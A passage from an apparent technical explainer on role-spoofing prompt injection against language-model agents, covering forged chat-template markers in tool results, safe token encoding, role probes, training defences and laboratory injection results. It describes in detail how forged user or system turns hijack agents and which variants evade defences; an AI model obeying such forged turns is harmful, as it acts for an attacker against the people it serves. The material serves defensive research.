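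Qwen3-8B behaved differently, with a gap of 8 points for direct harm and no established gap for data stealing. The markers' text alone raised direct-harm success from 20.4% to 75.3%. Capitalising one letter of each split marker lowered attack success by 39 points on this model and by less than 10 on any other, so Qwen3-8B's response to the markers seems to depend on their exact spelling. The larger Qwen3-32B had a gap of 18 points for direct harm.

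The gap also depends on the forged message. Zhan and colleagues wrote two more forged messages, which gave gaps of 55 and 62 points on Llama-3.1, close to the original gap. On Qwen3-8B, one gave a gap of 19 points and the other gave none. A single test message is therefore a poor measure of how much safe encoding helps on Qwen3-8B.

Switching the role in the forged message from system to user changed the gap by less than 3 points on Llama-3.1 and Qwen3-8B, so these two models apparently respond more to the turn boundary than to the role written after it. On GLM-4.5, the same switch shrank the direct-harm gap from 59 to 34 points, because the user marker worked much better than the system marker when encoded as plain subwords.

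Tests did not support two other explanations for the large gaps. To check whether the disruption mattered only because it fell right at the marker, Zhan and colleagues moved the extra tokens in the matched condition next to the marker. Every large gap they retested stayed above 40 points. Running Llama-3.1 on different inference software gave a gap of 55.0 points, compared with 55.2 originally on the same cases.

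In many tokenizers, the standard Hugging Face option leaves some markers untouched. A forged message built only from tool markers of this kind produced gaps of 9 to 20 points on the four models that have them. This attack was weaker than the forged system message on all four models, but the option would not have stopped it.

### Reasoning without the reserved id

Qwen3-8B normally writes out some reasoning before it acts. When Zhan and colleagues switched this off, the gap in direct-harm success rates between attacks with reserved ids and the split version grew from 8.1 to 49.8 points. Attacks with reserved ids became slightly more successful, while the split version's success rate fell from 75.3% to 35.8%. Most of the split attacks that no longer worked produced replies with no tool call.

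Switching reasoning off removed 60% to 99% of the success of attacks without reserved ids, but only 5% to 16% of the success of attacks with them. This suggests that the model can act on a reserved marker directly but often has to work out from the text that a subword marker is meant to start a new turn. On Qwen3-32B, the gap between the two success rates rose from 17.6 to 34.7 points when reasoning was switched off. On GLM-4.5 the gap barely changed, because attacks with subword markers succeeded only about 12% of the time even with reasoning on.

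An operator might expect reasoning to help a model notice a forgery. On Qwen3-8B it helped the attacker once the reserved ids were gone.

### Complete agent tasks

Zhan and colleagues repeated the comparison on 409 pairs of a user task and an attacker goal from AgentDojo. The gap was 10.3 points on Qwen3-8B (95% confidence interval 7.5 to 13.1) and 6.8 points on Qwen3-32B (95% confidence interval 4.7 to 9.1).

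These gaps are small compared with the 58 points on Llama-3.1, but fewer attacks succeed on AgentDojo in the first place, which limits how far the rate can fall. In the travel environment of a second set of tasks, Qwen3-8B had a matched rate of 30.2% and a split rate of 4.7%. That gap is 25.5 points, but removing the reserved ids stopped more than four fifths of the successful attacks. Llama-3.1, tested only on banking, fell from 19.1% to 6.7%. Qwen3-32B had almost no gap in the office environment, but fewer than one attack in ten succeeded there even with reserved ids.

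The AgentDojo results are better evidence about deployed agents because the attack has to achieve the attacker's goal in the environment. InjecAgent is more sensitive to the encoding because it stops at the agent's next action, before a later mistake can make the attack fail.

### One learned vector

Because a token id only selects an embedding, any authority that a reserved id has must come from that vector.

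To test this, Zhan and colleagues kept the reserved token sequence and replaced only the embedding at each forged marker. An outsider who submits text cannot do this. The experiment covered all 510 direct-harm cases on two models, with these success rates in percent:

| Embedding at the marker positions | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| The marker's own | 98.2 | 84.1 |
| Another reserved token's | 96.1 | 86.9 |
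| A similar ordinary token's | 98.4 | 78.2 |
| The average of the marker's subword embeddings | 58.4 | 76.9 |
| No replacement; marker split into subwords | 39.8 | 78.2 |

On both models, the vector of another reserved token, which normally serves a different purpose, worked about as well as the marker's own, so the authority is not specific to one token id. Averaging the subword embeddings did not reproduce it, although the average also occupies a single position. On Llama-3.1, a similar vector from the ordinary vocabulary fully restored the attack.

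The evidence from Llama-3.1 is much stronger than that from Qwen3-8B, where the split attack was only about 6 points weaker than the original, which left little difference to explain. On Llama-3.1, the boundary signal seems to cover a region of the embedding space that includes reserved tokens and at least some ordinary ones.

### What instruction tuning adds

A base model is trained only to continue text. Instruction tuning then trains it to answer messages in a chat format. If the reserved markers get their authority from instruction tuning, the tuned model should favour them more than the base model does.

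Attack success rates cannot show this, because base models do not end their turns and their output is hard to score. Zhan and colleagues compared logits instead, the scores that a model turns into probabilities. They supplied the beginning of a tool call and took the logit of the attacker's tool minus the logit of the user's tool. The identity gap is then the amount by which this difference is larger in the matched condition than in the split condition:

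| Model | Gap in the base model | Gap after instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.15 | 7.82 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.46 | 0.68 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | −2.60 | 0.33 |

A difference in logits is the logarithm of the odds between two options, so a gap of 0.68 means the reserved ids roughly double the odds of the attacker's tool against the user's (e^0.68 ≈ 2). For the tuned Qwen3-1.7B, they multiply the odds by about 2,500. None of the base models clearly preferred the reserved markers, and two tended to favor the alternative. In all three pairs, the preference shifted toward the reserved markers after tuning, while the effect of the extra tokens did not change significantly.

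Zhan and colleagues propose that because reserved markers appear only where a message begins or ends during instruction tuning, the model learns to treat their embeddings as a reliable sign of a new turn. It would then treat a forged marker with the same embedding the same way. This explanation fits the results, but the experiment compared finished models and did not vary the training data, so it can't show which part of the tuning caused the change.

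If the explanation is right, training a model to respect the message boundaries marked by its reserved tokens also increases the damage outsiders can do when the encoder lets them produce those tokens.

### Why an earlier experiment found no effect

Deng, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection*, had already split role markers on Qwen3-8B and reached the opposite conclusion, that the attack depends on tag-like syntax and not on specific special tokens. Cutting each marker into single characters lowered the probability of the target tool call from 100.00% to 99.99%. Removing the markers' brackets lowered it to 0.05%.

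On the same model, Zhan and colleagues found that splitting markers into characters lowered the attack's success rate by 54 points compared with a control of equal length. They attribute the disagreement to the measure used by Deng and colleagues, who had selected cases where their attack worked and a plain injection failed, then measured a probability that was already close to its maximum.

Probabilities change very little near 100%, even when the underlying scores move a lot. When Zhan and colleagues selected cases in the same way and measured the probability of the attacker's tool, it fell from 99.998% to 99.860% on Qwen3-8B. In a single case, that drop of about 0.14 percentage points would cut the odds from about 50,000 to 1 to about 700 to 1. On Llama-3.1, where the probability started lower, it fell from 95.5% to 55.7%.

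The ceiling is probably only part of the explanation. A model that picks the attacker's tool with a probability of 99.86% should almost always call it, but in the complete runs the attack failed far more often than that figure implies. The probability came from a prompt that already included the start of a tool call, with no reasoning before it, so it doesn't account for attacks that failed because the model chose something else after reasoning or never called a tool.

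The two teams may also have measured different things. Deng and colleagues describe their figure as the probability of the token that opens a tool call, while Zhan and colleagues read the tool's name. The teams also used different forged messages. The later experiment shows that splitting can have a large effect on Qwen3-8B, but it did not test the original template in complete runs.

It also shows that the 8-point gap on Qwen3-8B applies only when the marker is split into the tokenizer's normal subwords, which this model still recognises easily. Splitting the marker into single characters seems to make it much harder to recognise.

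### When the marker's text is enough

In *Nameless Tokenization*, Yang, Jang and Lim (2026) independently found a much smaller role for the reserved id in their simplest setting. They gave five open models 296 short tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a sentence, and injected an instruction to output a fixed string. The attack counted as successful if the string appeared in the reply. It succeeded 62.4% of the time without any marker, 92.8% with a forged user turn whose markers were encoded as text, and 99.9% when those markers were encoded as reserved ids. The markers' appearance therefore added 30.4 percentage points, and the reserved ids added another 7.1. With a differently worded instruction, the ids added nothing on average.

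Part of this is another ceiling. On Llama-3.1, the forged turn succeeded in 99.7% of cases without reserved ids, so the ids had almost nothing left to add. The picture changed when Yang and colleagues added a short warning to the system message, telling the model to treat the user's message as data and ignore instructions inside it:

| Model, with the warning | No marker | Marker as text | Marker as reserved id |
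|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.7 | 50.0 | 98.3 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 0.0 | 23.3 | 99.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.0 | 2.4 | 8.1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.3 | 100.0 | 98.3 |

On Llama-3.1 and Ministral, the warning stopped nearly all plain injections, but a forged turn with reserved ids got past it almost every time. With the warning in place, reserved ids raised the attack success rate over safe encoding by 48 points on Llama-3.1 and 76 on Ministral. The encoding made little difference on Gemma, where the warning was nearly enough by itself, or on gpt-oss, where the warning had no effect. Safe encoding helped most on models where the warning worked against plain injections but a forged turn boundary overrode it.

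Forged tool results depended heavily on the reserved token ids, even without the warning. When the ids were absent, the average success rate fell from 33.1% to 7.4% across the two models with a separate tool role. Nearly all of the drop came from Qwen3.8-27B, so this is weak evidence of a general effect.

Removing the reserved ids had the opposite effect on forged system messages. Without the warning, it raised their average success from 46.9% to 68.0%, and from 25.7% to 90.9% on Llama-3.1. By contrast, Zhan and colleagues saw a forged system message become much less effective on the same model. The results probably differ because the forged text started in different places. In Zhan and colleagues' test it started in a tool result, so a working boundary moved the instruction into a more trusted message. In Yang and colleagues' test it started in the user's message, so without a working boundary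 it stayed in the message the model was answering.

Safe encoding does not make every attack less likely to succeed. Operators who adopt it should test its effect wherever outside text enters the prompt, including user messages and tool results.

### Authority without the id

Zhan and colleagues tested an attacker who adapted to the safe encoding and recovered most of the lost success without producing any reserved id. The encoder still worked as guaranteed, but the model gave similar authority to other input.

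Removing the reserved id therefore does not remove the authority the model has learned to associate with it. The operator can still rule out exact copies of the template's boundary, which is worth doing because they are easy to make and very effective on several models. But the large gaps measure protection against an attacker who keeps using the original markers, and they overstate the protection against one who changes tactics.

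All of these measurements come from open-weight models whose token ids the experimenters could set themselves. The four model families in the main experiment are also more than a year old. Closed frontier models are vulnerable to role spoofing too, but a hosted API that accepts only strings doesn't allow the same comparison, so nobody outside the provider can tell how much a closed model relies on its reserved tokens. Operators who host their own model can measure this reliance by running their injection tests once with each encoding and comparing the success rates.

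## Forged roles in ordinary text, and defences inside the model

Even if the online shop encodes the courier's page correctly, so that no text on it becomes a reserved id, the page can contain a passage that looks like a new message from the customer. How the assistant handles that passage depends on the second guarantee, that the model treats reserved tokens, and only those, as boundaries.

Developers train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks sources of instructions in case they conflict. System and developer messages outrank the user's messages, and the model should treat tool results as information, not as instructions. Many attacks try to get a model to ignore this ranking, but role spoofing depends on the model following it. If the model mistakes text in a tool result for a user's message, the hierarchy requires it to follow the instructions in that text.

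### A reliable rule that training need not produce

Even a two-layer transformer, a small version of the network design behind most language models, could in principle find the true speaker by reading the role after the last reserved start marker. Ezra Edelman and colleagues construct one in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*.

In each layer of a transformer, every position in the sequence collects information from itself and earlier positions, mostly from those with the highest attention scores. In the construction's first layer, each token collects information from the token just before it. The word "user" or "tool" then carries a record of whether it follows a real start marker, a forged one or neither. The second layer gives each position *j* a score:

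score(*j*) = κ*j* + β(*n* + *s* + η*f*)

Here *n* is 1 if the token is one of the two role words, *s* is 1 if a real start marker comes just before it, and *f* is 1 if a forged marker does. Each is otherwise 0. The constant κ raises the scores of recent positions, β raises the scores of role words that follow a marker, and η, which lies between 0 and 1, sets how much a forged marker counts. The network reads the role from the position with the highest score.

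Suppose a conversation has at most 100 tokens, with κ = 12 and β = 2,400. The courier's page is a tool message with its role word at position 10, and a forged header inside it puts "user" at position 50. The genuine role word scores 12 × 10 + 2,400 × 2 = 4,920. If η is 0, the forged one scores 12 × 50 + 2,400 = 3,000, so the network correctly reads "tool". If η is 1, the forged one scores 12 × 50 + 2,400 × 2 = 5,400, so the network reads "user".

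In a conversation without forged markers, *f* is 0 everywhere and η has no effect on anything the network computes. Ordinary training conversations therefore give no reason to prefer the safe value. A model could also ignore the markers and judge by content, because short requests usually come from users and structured data usually comes from tools. The three rules agree on clean conversations and differ under attack:

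| Rule for finding the speaker | No attack | Misleading content | Forged markers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge by content | Correct | Fooled | Correct | Fooled |
| Trust real and forged markers | Correct | Correct | Fooled | Fooled |
| Trust reserved markers only | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |

Edelman and colleagues prove the results in the two lower rows for every conversation up to the maximum length. The result in the top row holds with high probability if the content differs enough between roles. They do not prove which rule training will select, so that has to be determined by experiment.

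### Tests on commercial models

The experiments used 24 short agent tasks involving bank accounts, documents, calendars, email and climate control. The user's task and the attacker's task came from the same pool, so a model could not reliably spot the attack by the kind of task it asked for. The attacker's task arrived in a tool result, inside a forged conversation whose markers reached the model as ordinary tokens. The attack succeeded in 100% of cases on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5, in 98.8% on Claude Sonnet 5 and in 98.5% on Gemini 3.5 Flash, but in only 72.5% on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

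AgentDojo's tasks are harder, and some of its attack goals are so plainly malicious that a model may refuse them whoever asks. Edelman and colleagues therefore measured how often each model carried out the same task when the real user requested it, and divided the injection rate by this control rate. They used more than a hundred random pairs of tasks per model from the benchmark's office environment:

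| Model | User asks (%) | Injected (%) | Injection-to-control ratio (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6 | 29.7 | 103.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9 | 45.2 | 96.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8 | 47.8 | 96.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.6 | 61.7 | 92.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.5 | 43.2 | 65.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8 | 22.0 | 63.1 |

A ratio near 100% means the model obeyed the forged user about as often as the real one. Opus 5's ratio is within the margin of error of 100%, so it does not show that the model prefers forgeries. Gemini 3.1 Pro's result suggests that its partial resistance in the simpler tasks was specific to that setting.

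These tests gave the attacker more freedom than many real tools would, because the main tests did not escape tool output. Software often puts this output into a format such as JSON or YAML and escapes it, replacing line breaks and quotation marks with codes. In a follow-up with AgentDojo's usual YAML output, the ratio for GPT-5.4 was 86.6%, while the attack did not work on Opus 5. With JSON output and escaped line breaks and quotation marks, the attack worked on both models, with ratios of 82.6% for GPT-5.4 and 83.6% for Opus 5. The shop should still escape the courier's page, since that takes little effort, but it cannot count on escaping to stop a forged message.

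### Style as a sign of who is speaking

Ye and colleagues attribute such failures to role confusion, in which a model assigns text to a role based on how it sounds rather than where it came from. To measure this, they trained role probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a token's role from the vector the model computes for that token in one of its layers.

Ye and colleagues trained their probes on ordinary web text, wrapping each passage in the markers of five roles in turn: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. Because the words were identical across roles, the probes could learn only the effect of the markers. Training on real conversations would not have isolated this effect, because user messages have both user markers and a user's style.

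They then applied the probes to 200 real conversations on four open models. When they wrapped the users' text in tool markers, the probes gave it a 76% to 88% probability of being user text, and never more than 20% of being tool output. Although the probes had learned only from the markers, the markers had almost no effect on the score in a closer look at gpt-oss-20b. Text in the style of the model's own reasoning scored 85% as reasoning with the correct markers, 83% with no markers and 85% inside a user message.

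The scores also predicted whether attacks succeeded. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, the command stayed the same while the text around it varied. The attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group where the command scored lowest as user text, and 70% in the group where it scored highest. This is good evidence that the probes measure something relevant, but weaker evidence that what they measure causes the attacks to succeed, because the surrounding text could have made the command more persuasive in other ways. In a separate test of forged reasoning, rewording the same argument in a different style cut the success rate from 61% to 10%.

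Ye and colleagues also found that text scored lower as system text the further it was from the start of the prompt, and that inserting genuine system markers did not raise the score. They offer this as an explanation for the earlier observation that models follow long system prompts less reliably. If they are right, the last rules in a long system message from the shop would carry less authority than the first.

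Edelman and colleagues agree that content misleads models but found that forged structure does too. They showed models a conversation and asked whether a snippet came from a tool result. In one version, only the content was misleading. In the other, the messages were filled with random web text, so only the forged markers could mislead. Gemini 3.6 Flash was hardly ever wrong in the first version and failed in the second, while GPT-5.4 made more mistakes over content than over forged markers. The results changed with the wording of the question, so they are a poor basis for ranking models, but they do show that style is not the only cue models use to judge where text came from.

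### Why reserved ids mattered more in other tests

These results seem to conflict with the identity gap that Zhan and colleagues measured. On Llama-3.1-8B, encoding forged markers as subwords cut the success of direct-harm attacks from 97.8% to 39.7%. If a model processes forged markers the same way as real ones, removing the reserved ids should have made no difference.

Differences between the models tested explain some of this. None of the four open-weight families that Zhan and colleagues tested appears in the commercial tests. Ye and colleagues probed two gpt-oss models, Nemotron-3 and a Qwen3 model. Qwen3 is the only family both groups tested, and it is the one where reserved ids mattered least. Nobody has published role-probe scores for Llama-3.1 alongside its identity gap, which would be the natural comparison.

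The forged text also differed. In their main test, Zhan and colleagues reused one forged system message, while Edelman and colleagues wrote forgeries that combined misleading content with misleading structure. A model that combines several cues may reject a forgery with only one strong cue and accept one with several. Edelman and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, writing that the attack still works without reserved ids "when implemented correctly".

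The two teams also measured success differently, and the same behaviour can produce a high ratio and a low success rate. Claude Opus 5's ratio of 103.6% corresponds to a raw success rate of 29.7%, lower than the 39.7% that counted as a large improvement on Llama-3.1. The tasks differ, so the raw rates are not directly comparable either.

The findings are compatible because the commercial tests used only the ordinary encoding. An attack can succeed often without reserved ids and more often with them, as it did on Qwen3-8B. Both sets of results are evidence against the second guarantee, because every model tested gave some authority to text that no reserved token had marked as a new message.

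### Reserved delimiters combined with training

Some defences keep reserved markers and train the model to rely on them. *StruQ* (2024) separates the instruction, the data and the response with reserved tokens, and a filter in front of the model keeps users from producing those tokens. It also fine-tunes the model on examples in which the data contains injected instructions and the correct response ignores them.

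*StruQ* started from the Alpaca training set, which marked each section in ordinary text with hash signs, a word such as "instruction" and a colon. An experiment replaced some or all of these parts with reserved tokens, keeping the filter and the kind of training the same. Replacing every part gave strong security without making the model less useful. *StruQ* had adopted reserved delimiters because users cannot create them, but in the experiment they also made the trained model more resistant to attack. A likely reason is that an attacker can write something close to a textual delimiter even when a filter removes exact copies, but nothing in ordinary text closely resembles a delimiter made entirely of reserved tokens.

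SecAlign, from an overlapping team, changes the training method to preference optimisation. For a prompt that contains an injection, training raises the probability of a response to the real instruction relative to a response to the injected one. Meta SecAlign applies the method to Llama models and gives untrusted data its own message role.

A model can learn to resist the attacks it is trained on without learning to tell who is speaking. Ye and colleagues distinguish between recognising that text came from a tool, which would protect against new attacks, and recognising a familiar attack pattern, which would not. They suggest using role probes to find out which one a defence has taught.

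Edelman and colleagues tested a version of this worry on a two-layer toy model. They trained it first mostly on unstructured text, then on conversations with reserved markers, and finally on attacks in which one role's message contained another role's typical content. After the second stage, the model was nearly perfect on clean conversations and resisted forged markers, but misleading content fooled it. It attended mainly to nearby content and hardly at all to the markers.

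After the last stage, the model resisted misleading content but became vulnerable to forged markers, and an attack that combined the two still worked. Its attention had moved from the content to the most recent role word at the start of a message, whether the marker in front of that word was real or forged. In terms of the two-layer construction, training had taught the network to use markers but had not pushed it to set η to 0.

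The same team then fine-tuned two copies of Qwen3.5-27B, one against misleading content and one against forged markers, and asked each who had sent a given snippet. All attack formats in the test were absent from the training. The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

| Test | Original model | Trained against misleading content | Trained against forged markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 100 | 100 | 100 |
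| Misleading content | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Forged markers in Qwen's own format | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Forged markers in other formats | 0 | 36.2 | 100 |

Training against one kind of attack protected the model against new attacks of that kind, but barely against the other kind. This is a serious problem for developers who train only against suspicious-sounding instructions. The result is also somewhat encouraging, because training against some forged formats protected against others, including the one Qwen's own template uses. The experiment didn't train a model on both kinds of attack, so it doesn't show how well that would work. Edelman and colleagues accept that more training examples may eventually stop the attacks they studied, but they consider this defence brittle because the model may still learn a rule that fails on the next variation.

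### Marking the role in every vector

A reserved marker indicates the role only once, at the start of a message, and the model has to apply that role to all the text that follows. Another group of defences labels each token with its role, so the role doesn't depend on a distant marker.

Instructional segment embeddings do this by addition. The model holds one extra learned vector for each role and adds it to the embedding of every token in that role's messages:

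input vector = embedding of the token id + vector of the role

If the shop used such a model, every token on the courier's page would carry the tool vector, including any forged marker and everything after it. The serving software picks the vector from its own record of where the text came from, so nothing the courier writes can change it. How the model responds to these labels still depends on its training.

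*ASIDE* (2025) instead rotates the embeddings of data tokens by 90 degrees and leaves those of instruction tokens unchanged. The vector (3, 1), for example, would become (−1, 3), which has the same length. A longer vector can be rotated in the same way, two numbers at a time. Every vocabulary entry thus has one form for instructions and another for data, and the model needs no additional parameters.

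In tests on Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, *ASIDE* separated instructions from data much better than the unmodified design or segment embeddings, without making the models less useful. It also lowered attack success on benchmarks of direct and indirect prompt injection, without safety training, examples of attacks or warnings in the prompt. This is encouraging because the improvement came from how the input was represented.

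But *ASIDE* tested only single exchanges, in which each token is clearly either instruction or data. The shop's conversation has system instructions, customer messages, tool results and earlier replies, and a reply may quote the courier's page. One rotation provides two labels, too few for a four-level hierarchy. *ASIDE* lists longer conversations and other transformations as next steps. The method also requires the operator to change the model's input layer and fine-tune the result, which rules out anyone who uses a model through an API that accepts only strings.

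Adding position gaps is a smaller change. A transformer receives each token's position, normally numbered consecutively. If the system message occupies positions 1 to 40, the user's message starts at 41. With a gap of 100, it would start at 141, and the jump would signal to the model that a new message had begun. A tool result cannot create such a jump, because the serving software assigns the positions. This approach is consistent with evidence that position already influences which text a model treats as system text, but a gap marks only where a message starts, not who wrote it.

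A more radical design gives each role a separate stream of tokens. Edelman and colleagues point out that the research on role embeddings, position gaps and separate streams reports better resistance to prompt injection but never tests forged markers. These designs seem best suited to stopping that attack. A forged header on the courier's page would carry the tool label on every token, or lack the expected jump in position, but a model could still learn to give the header more weight than the label.

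### Comparing the perceived role with the true one

An operator can also leave the model unchanged and monitor it for role confusion. The serving software has a record of each message's true role. If it could also detect which role the model has assigned to a piece of text, any mismatch would be a warning.

Edelman and colleagues first tried asking the model who had sent each part of the conversation. On ordinary attacks, this flagged every successful injection and no clean text in 1,000 conversations per condition. However, it requires a lot of extra computation, and detection fell from 100% to 25% on Qwen3.5-27B and to zero on Gemma 4 31B when the injected text also tried to influence what the model would say about where that text came from.

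They then turned to probes, which read the model's internal vectors without asking it anything. These probes still caught every attack in the same manipulated conversations. Ye and colleagues had raised the idea of using role probes as detectors but left it open, and their original design proved weak for this purpose. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) adapted it to look for untrusted text that a model represents as system text. The adapted probes scored between 0.631 and 0.822 on a Qwen and a Gemma model, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation of attacks from harmless text. The paper describes this work as exploratory.

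Edelman and colleagues mainly changed the training data, using whole conversations instead of single messages and filling them with random tokens. Because the markers were real but the text was meaningless, a probe could learn a token's role only from the markers' effect on the model's internal vectors. Each probe combined the vectors from all layers and predicted whether a token belonged to a tool result. The detector gave each tool result the score of its highest-scoring token, which prevents an attacker from hiding an injection in a long stretch of harmless text.

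On both models, the new probes caught more than 99% of successful attacks with no false alarms. They did better than the best of over a hundred versions of the earlier design and than classifiers trained directly on injections. The positive test cases included only attacks that had fooled the model at least once in eight runs, which is reasonable because an operator mainly wants to catch the attacks that work.

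The probe raised no false alarms in 2,156 clean runs, but even if those runs were a random sample of real use, the true rate could still be about one in 700. Real use also contains material that could confuse the probe, such as a tool result that quotes a support chat and so legitimately includes text from a user. An attacker who can query the probe might also find text that the model obeys and the probe misses. The attack on self-reporting was a first test of adaptation, but it was not designed to fool the probe.

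Role probes detect only text that the model has assigned to the wrong role, so they miss an injection that the model correctly classifies as tool output but follows anyway. They also depend on correct records of where text came from. If the shop pastes the courier's page into its system message, the software will record the page as system text, and the probe will find no mismatch if the model also treats it as a system instruction.

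### What laboratories report using

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 says that in many of the company's products, probes inspect each tool result before the model acts on it and flag content that looks like an injected instruction. This test differs from comparing perceived and true roles, and it could in principle catch injections that involve no role spoofing. Some products add a second classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls, so an attack has to get past both.

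The probes helped most on models that were easier to attack. In coding tasks, an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. Without extended reasoning, 17.44% of attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8, and the probes reduced this to 4.11%. On Opus 5 with reasoning, the rate fell from 0.56% to 0.18% (about 45 successes to about 14). The rate hardly changed for Claude Mythos 5, and the number of scenarios with at least one success rose from 8 to 11, though chance could explain a difference of that size at such low rates.

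OpenAI relies more on training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes an automated agent called GPT-Red that generates attacks, which the model learns to resist while still completing legitimate tasks. On the company's own tests, resistance to instructions hidden in outside content rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, and the score for respecting the instruction hierarchy reached 99.99%. In a test with the security company Gray Swan, an attacker with 15 attempts per scenario had an estimated 8.5% chance of success, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The internal tests use the same GPT-Red approach as the training, so Gray Swan's result is probably the better guide to unfamiliar attacks.

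Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test it includes. The role-spoofing experiments did not test Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra on agent tasks, so there is no published figure for how often either model obeys a forged user.

Two results for Opus 5 look contradictory. On an earlier set of Gray Swan attacks, an attacker had a 2.0% chance of success within 15 attempts, but forged user messages succeeded every time in the 24-task test. The attacker's goal may explain part of the difference. Gray Swan's scenarios involve irreversible harm, such as destroying data or sending money, and a model can refuse such an action without knowing who asked for it. In the 24-task test, many of the attacker's requests were ones a real user might make.

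The shop's assistant mostly handles ordinary requests like these. Customers change their delivery address every day, so a forged request to change one contains nothing suspicious that would lead a model to refuse it. A laboratory's low attack success rate on harmful actions is therefore a poor guide for the shop. The shop would learn more by comparing how often its assistant carries out an everyday request from a tool result with how often it carries out the same request from a customer.

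## One text, many token sequences

Ordinary words, like forged markers, can be encoded as more than one token sequence, and a person reading the text cannot tell which one the model received. The third guarantee is that the model receives only the canonical sequence.

### Encoding and decoding as functions

Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*, define a tokenizer as a pair of functions. The encoding function, enc, maps a string to a token sequence. The decoding function, dec, maps a token sequence back to a string by joining the text of its entries. For every string *x*:

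dec(enc(*x*)) = *x*

Encoding therefore loses no information, provided that the normalizer leaves the text alone. A tokenizer that lowercases its input fails this condition.

Different token sequences can decode to the same string, so the reverse equation, enc(dec(*t*)) = *t*, fails for many token sequences *t*. In the toy vocabulary, (2, 2) and 3 both decode to "abab", but enc("abab") is 3.

A token sequence is canonical if decoding it and re-encoding the resulting text gives the same sequence. Because BPE applies its merges in a fixed order, the canonical sequence is not always the shortest. For example, GPT-2's tokenizer splits "Thinging" into three tokens, "T", "hing" and "ing", although the two tokens "Th" and "inging" decode to the same string.

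A short recursion counts the token sequences for a text. Let N(*j*) be the number of ways to split the first *j* characters into vocabulary entries. N(0) is 1, because there is one way to split an empty string. For each later position:

N(*j*) = the sum of N(*j* − length of *v*) over all vocabulary entries *v* that end at position *j*

For "abab", this gives:

| Position | Text so far | Entries that end here | Number of splits |
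|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | a | N(0) = 1 |
| 2 | ab | b, ab | N(1) + N(0) = 2 |
| 3 | aba | a | N(2) = 2 |
| 4 | abab | b, ab, abab | N(3) + N(2) + N(0) = 5 |

The five token sequences are:

| Entries | Token ids | Canonical? |
|---|---|---|
| abab | 3 | Yes |
| ab, ab | 2, 2 | No |
| ab, a, b | 2, 0, 1 | No |
| a, b, ab | 0, 1, 2 | No |
| a, b, a, b | 0, 1, 0, 1 | No |

The number of possible token sequences grows exponentially with the length of the text. Ten repetitions of "ab", a text of 20 characters, have 5,741 token sequences under the same four entries. The canonical sequence is id 3 repeated five times.

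*Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) draws the possible token sequences as a diagram with a node for each position in the text and a link for each matching vocabulary entry. Each path through the diagram is one token sequence. The counts also let a program sample the sequences uniformly at random. Working backwards from the end of "abab", it would pick b or ab as the last entry with probability 2/5 each and abab with probability 1/5. Choosing the earlier entries in the same way gives each of the five sequences an equal chance.

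### Who can deliver a non-canonical sequence

The courier who writes the shop's tracking page supplies characters, and the shop or its provider encodes them. The encoder always returns the same token ids for the same string. The courier could change the ids by adding a typo, but that would also change the text, and anyone reading it could see the typo. An API that accepts only strings therefore keeps outsiders from choosing among the token sequences for a text.

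Encoding untrusted spans separately can change the token ids where outside text meets other text, such as when the shop pastes a page into the middle of a message. If one piece ends in "ab" and the next begins with "ab", the model receives the ids 2, 2 instead of 3. The shop's software still sets where the text is cut, and the courier cannot change it.

Interfaces that accept token ids lack this protection. *ProRL Agent* (2026) describes an agent-training system that sends prompt ids straight to the model server and keeps the ids of earlier replies unchanged. This is safe as long as only the operator's own software can use the interface. Customers with access could choose any token sequence for their text. They could also insert reserved ids, which would break the first guarantee as well.

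The training system in *Miles v0.1* (2026) avoids this problem. Agents send ordinary messages, and the server converts them to token ids and overrides any token fields an agent supplies.

The model's output doesn't pass through the encoder, so it need not be canonical. In *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2025) had models translate, spell-check and rephrase short texts, repeating each prompt 100 times. Qwen2.5-7B produced the same German sentence with 26 tokens in one run and 28 in another because it split "südöstlichen" and "Brasilien" differently. Across these tasks and a mathematics benchmark, between 5% and 29% of the German outputs from two open models were non-canonical. OpenAI and Anthropic models also sometimes returned identical text with different token counts.

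Dong and Qin (2026), in *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, found lower rates on arithmetic and school mathematics problems, where decoding and re-encoding changed at most 5.2% of outputs and at most 0.08% of tokens. The share of outputs is much larger because a single unusual token makes the whole output non-canonical. Chatzi and colleagues prove that with BPE, WordPiece and Unigram tokenizers, a non-canonical sequence stays non-canonical whatever tokens follow.

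Non-canonical splits also tend to persist. In longer translations by one OpenAI model, once a word had appeared with such a split, all its later occurrences were split the same way in 88% of cases. This suggests that the model was copying its earlier tokens, a pattern invisible to readers of the translation.

### How well models read unusual splits

A model trained almost entirely on canonical sequences might be expected to fail on other ones. To find out, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, ran three instruction-tuned models on 20 benchmarks. They left the text of each prompt unchanged but split it at random into smaller pieces than the tokenizer would produce, or into single characters. The table shows the percentage of normal performance that each model retained, averaged over the benchmarks:

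| Model | Random splits | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4 | 90.8 |
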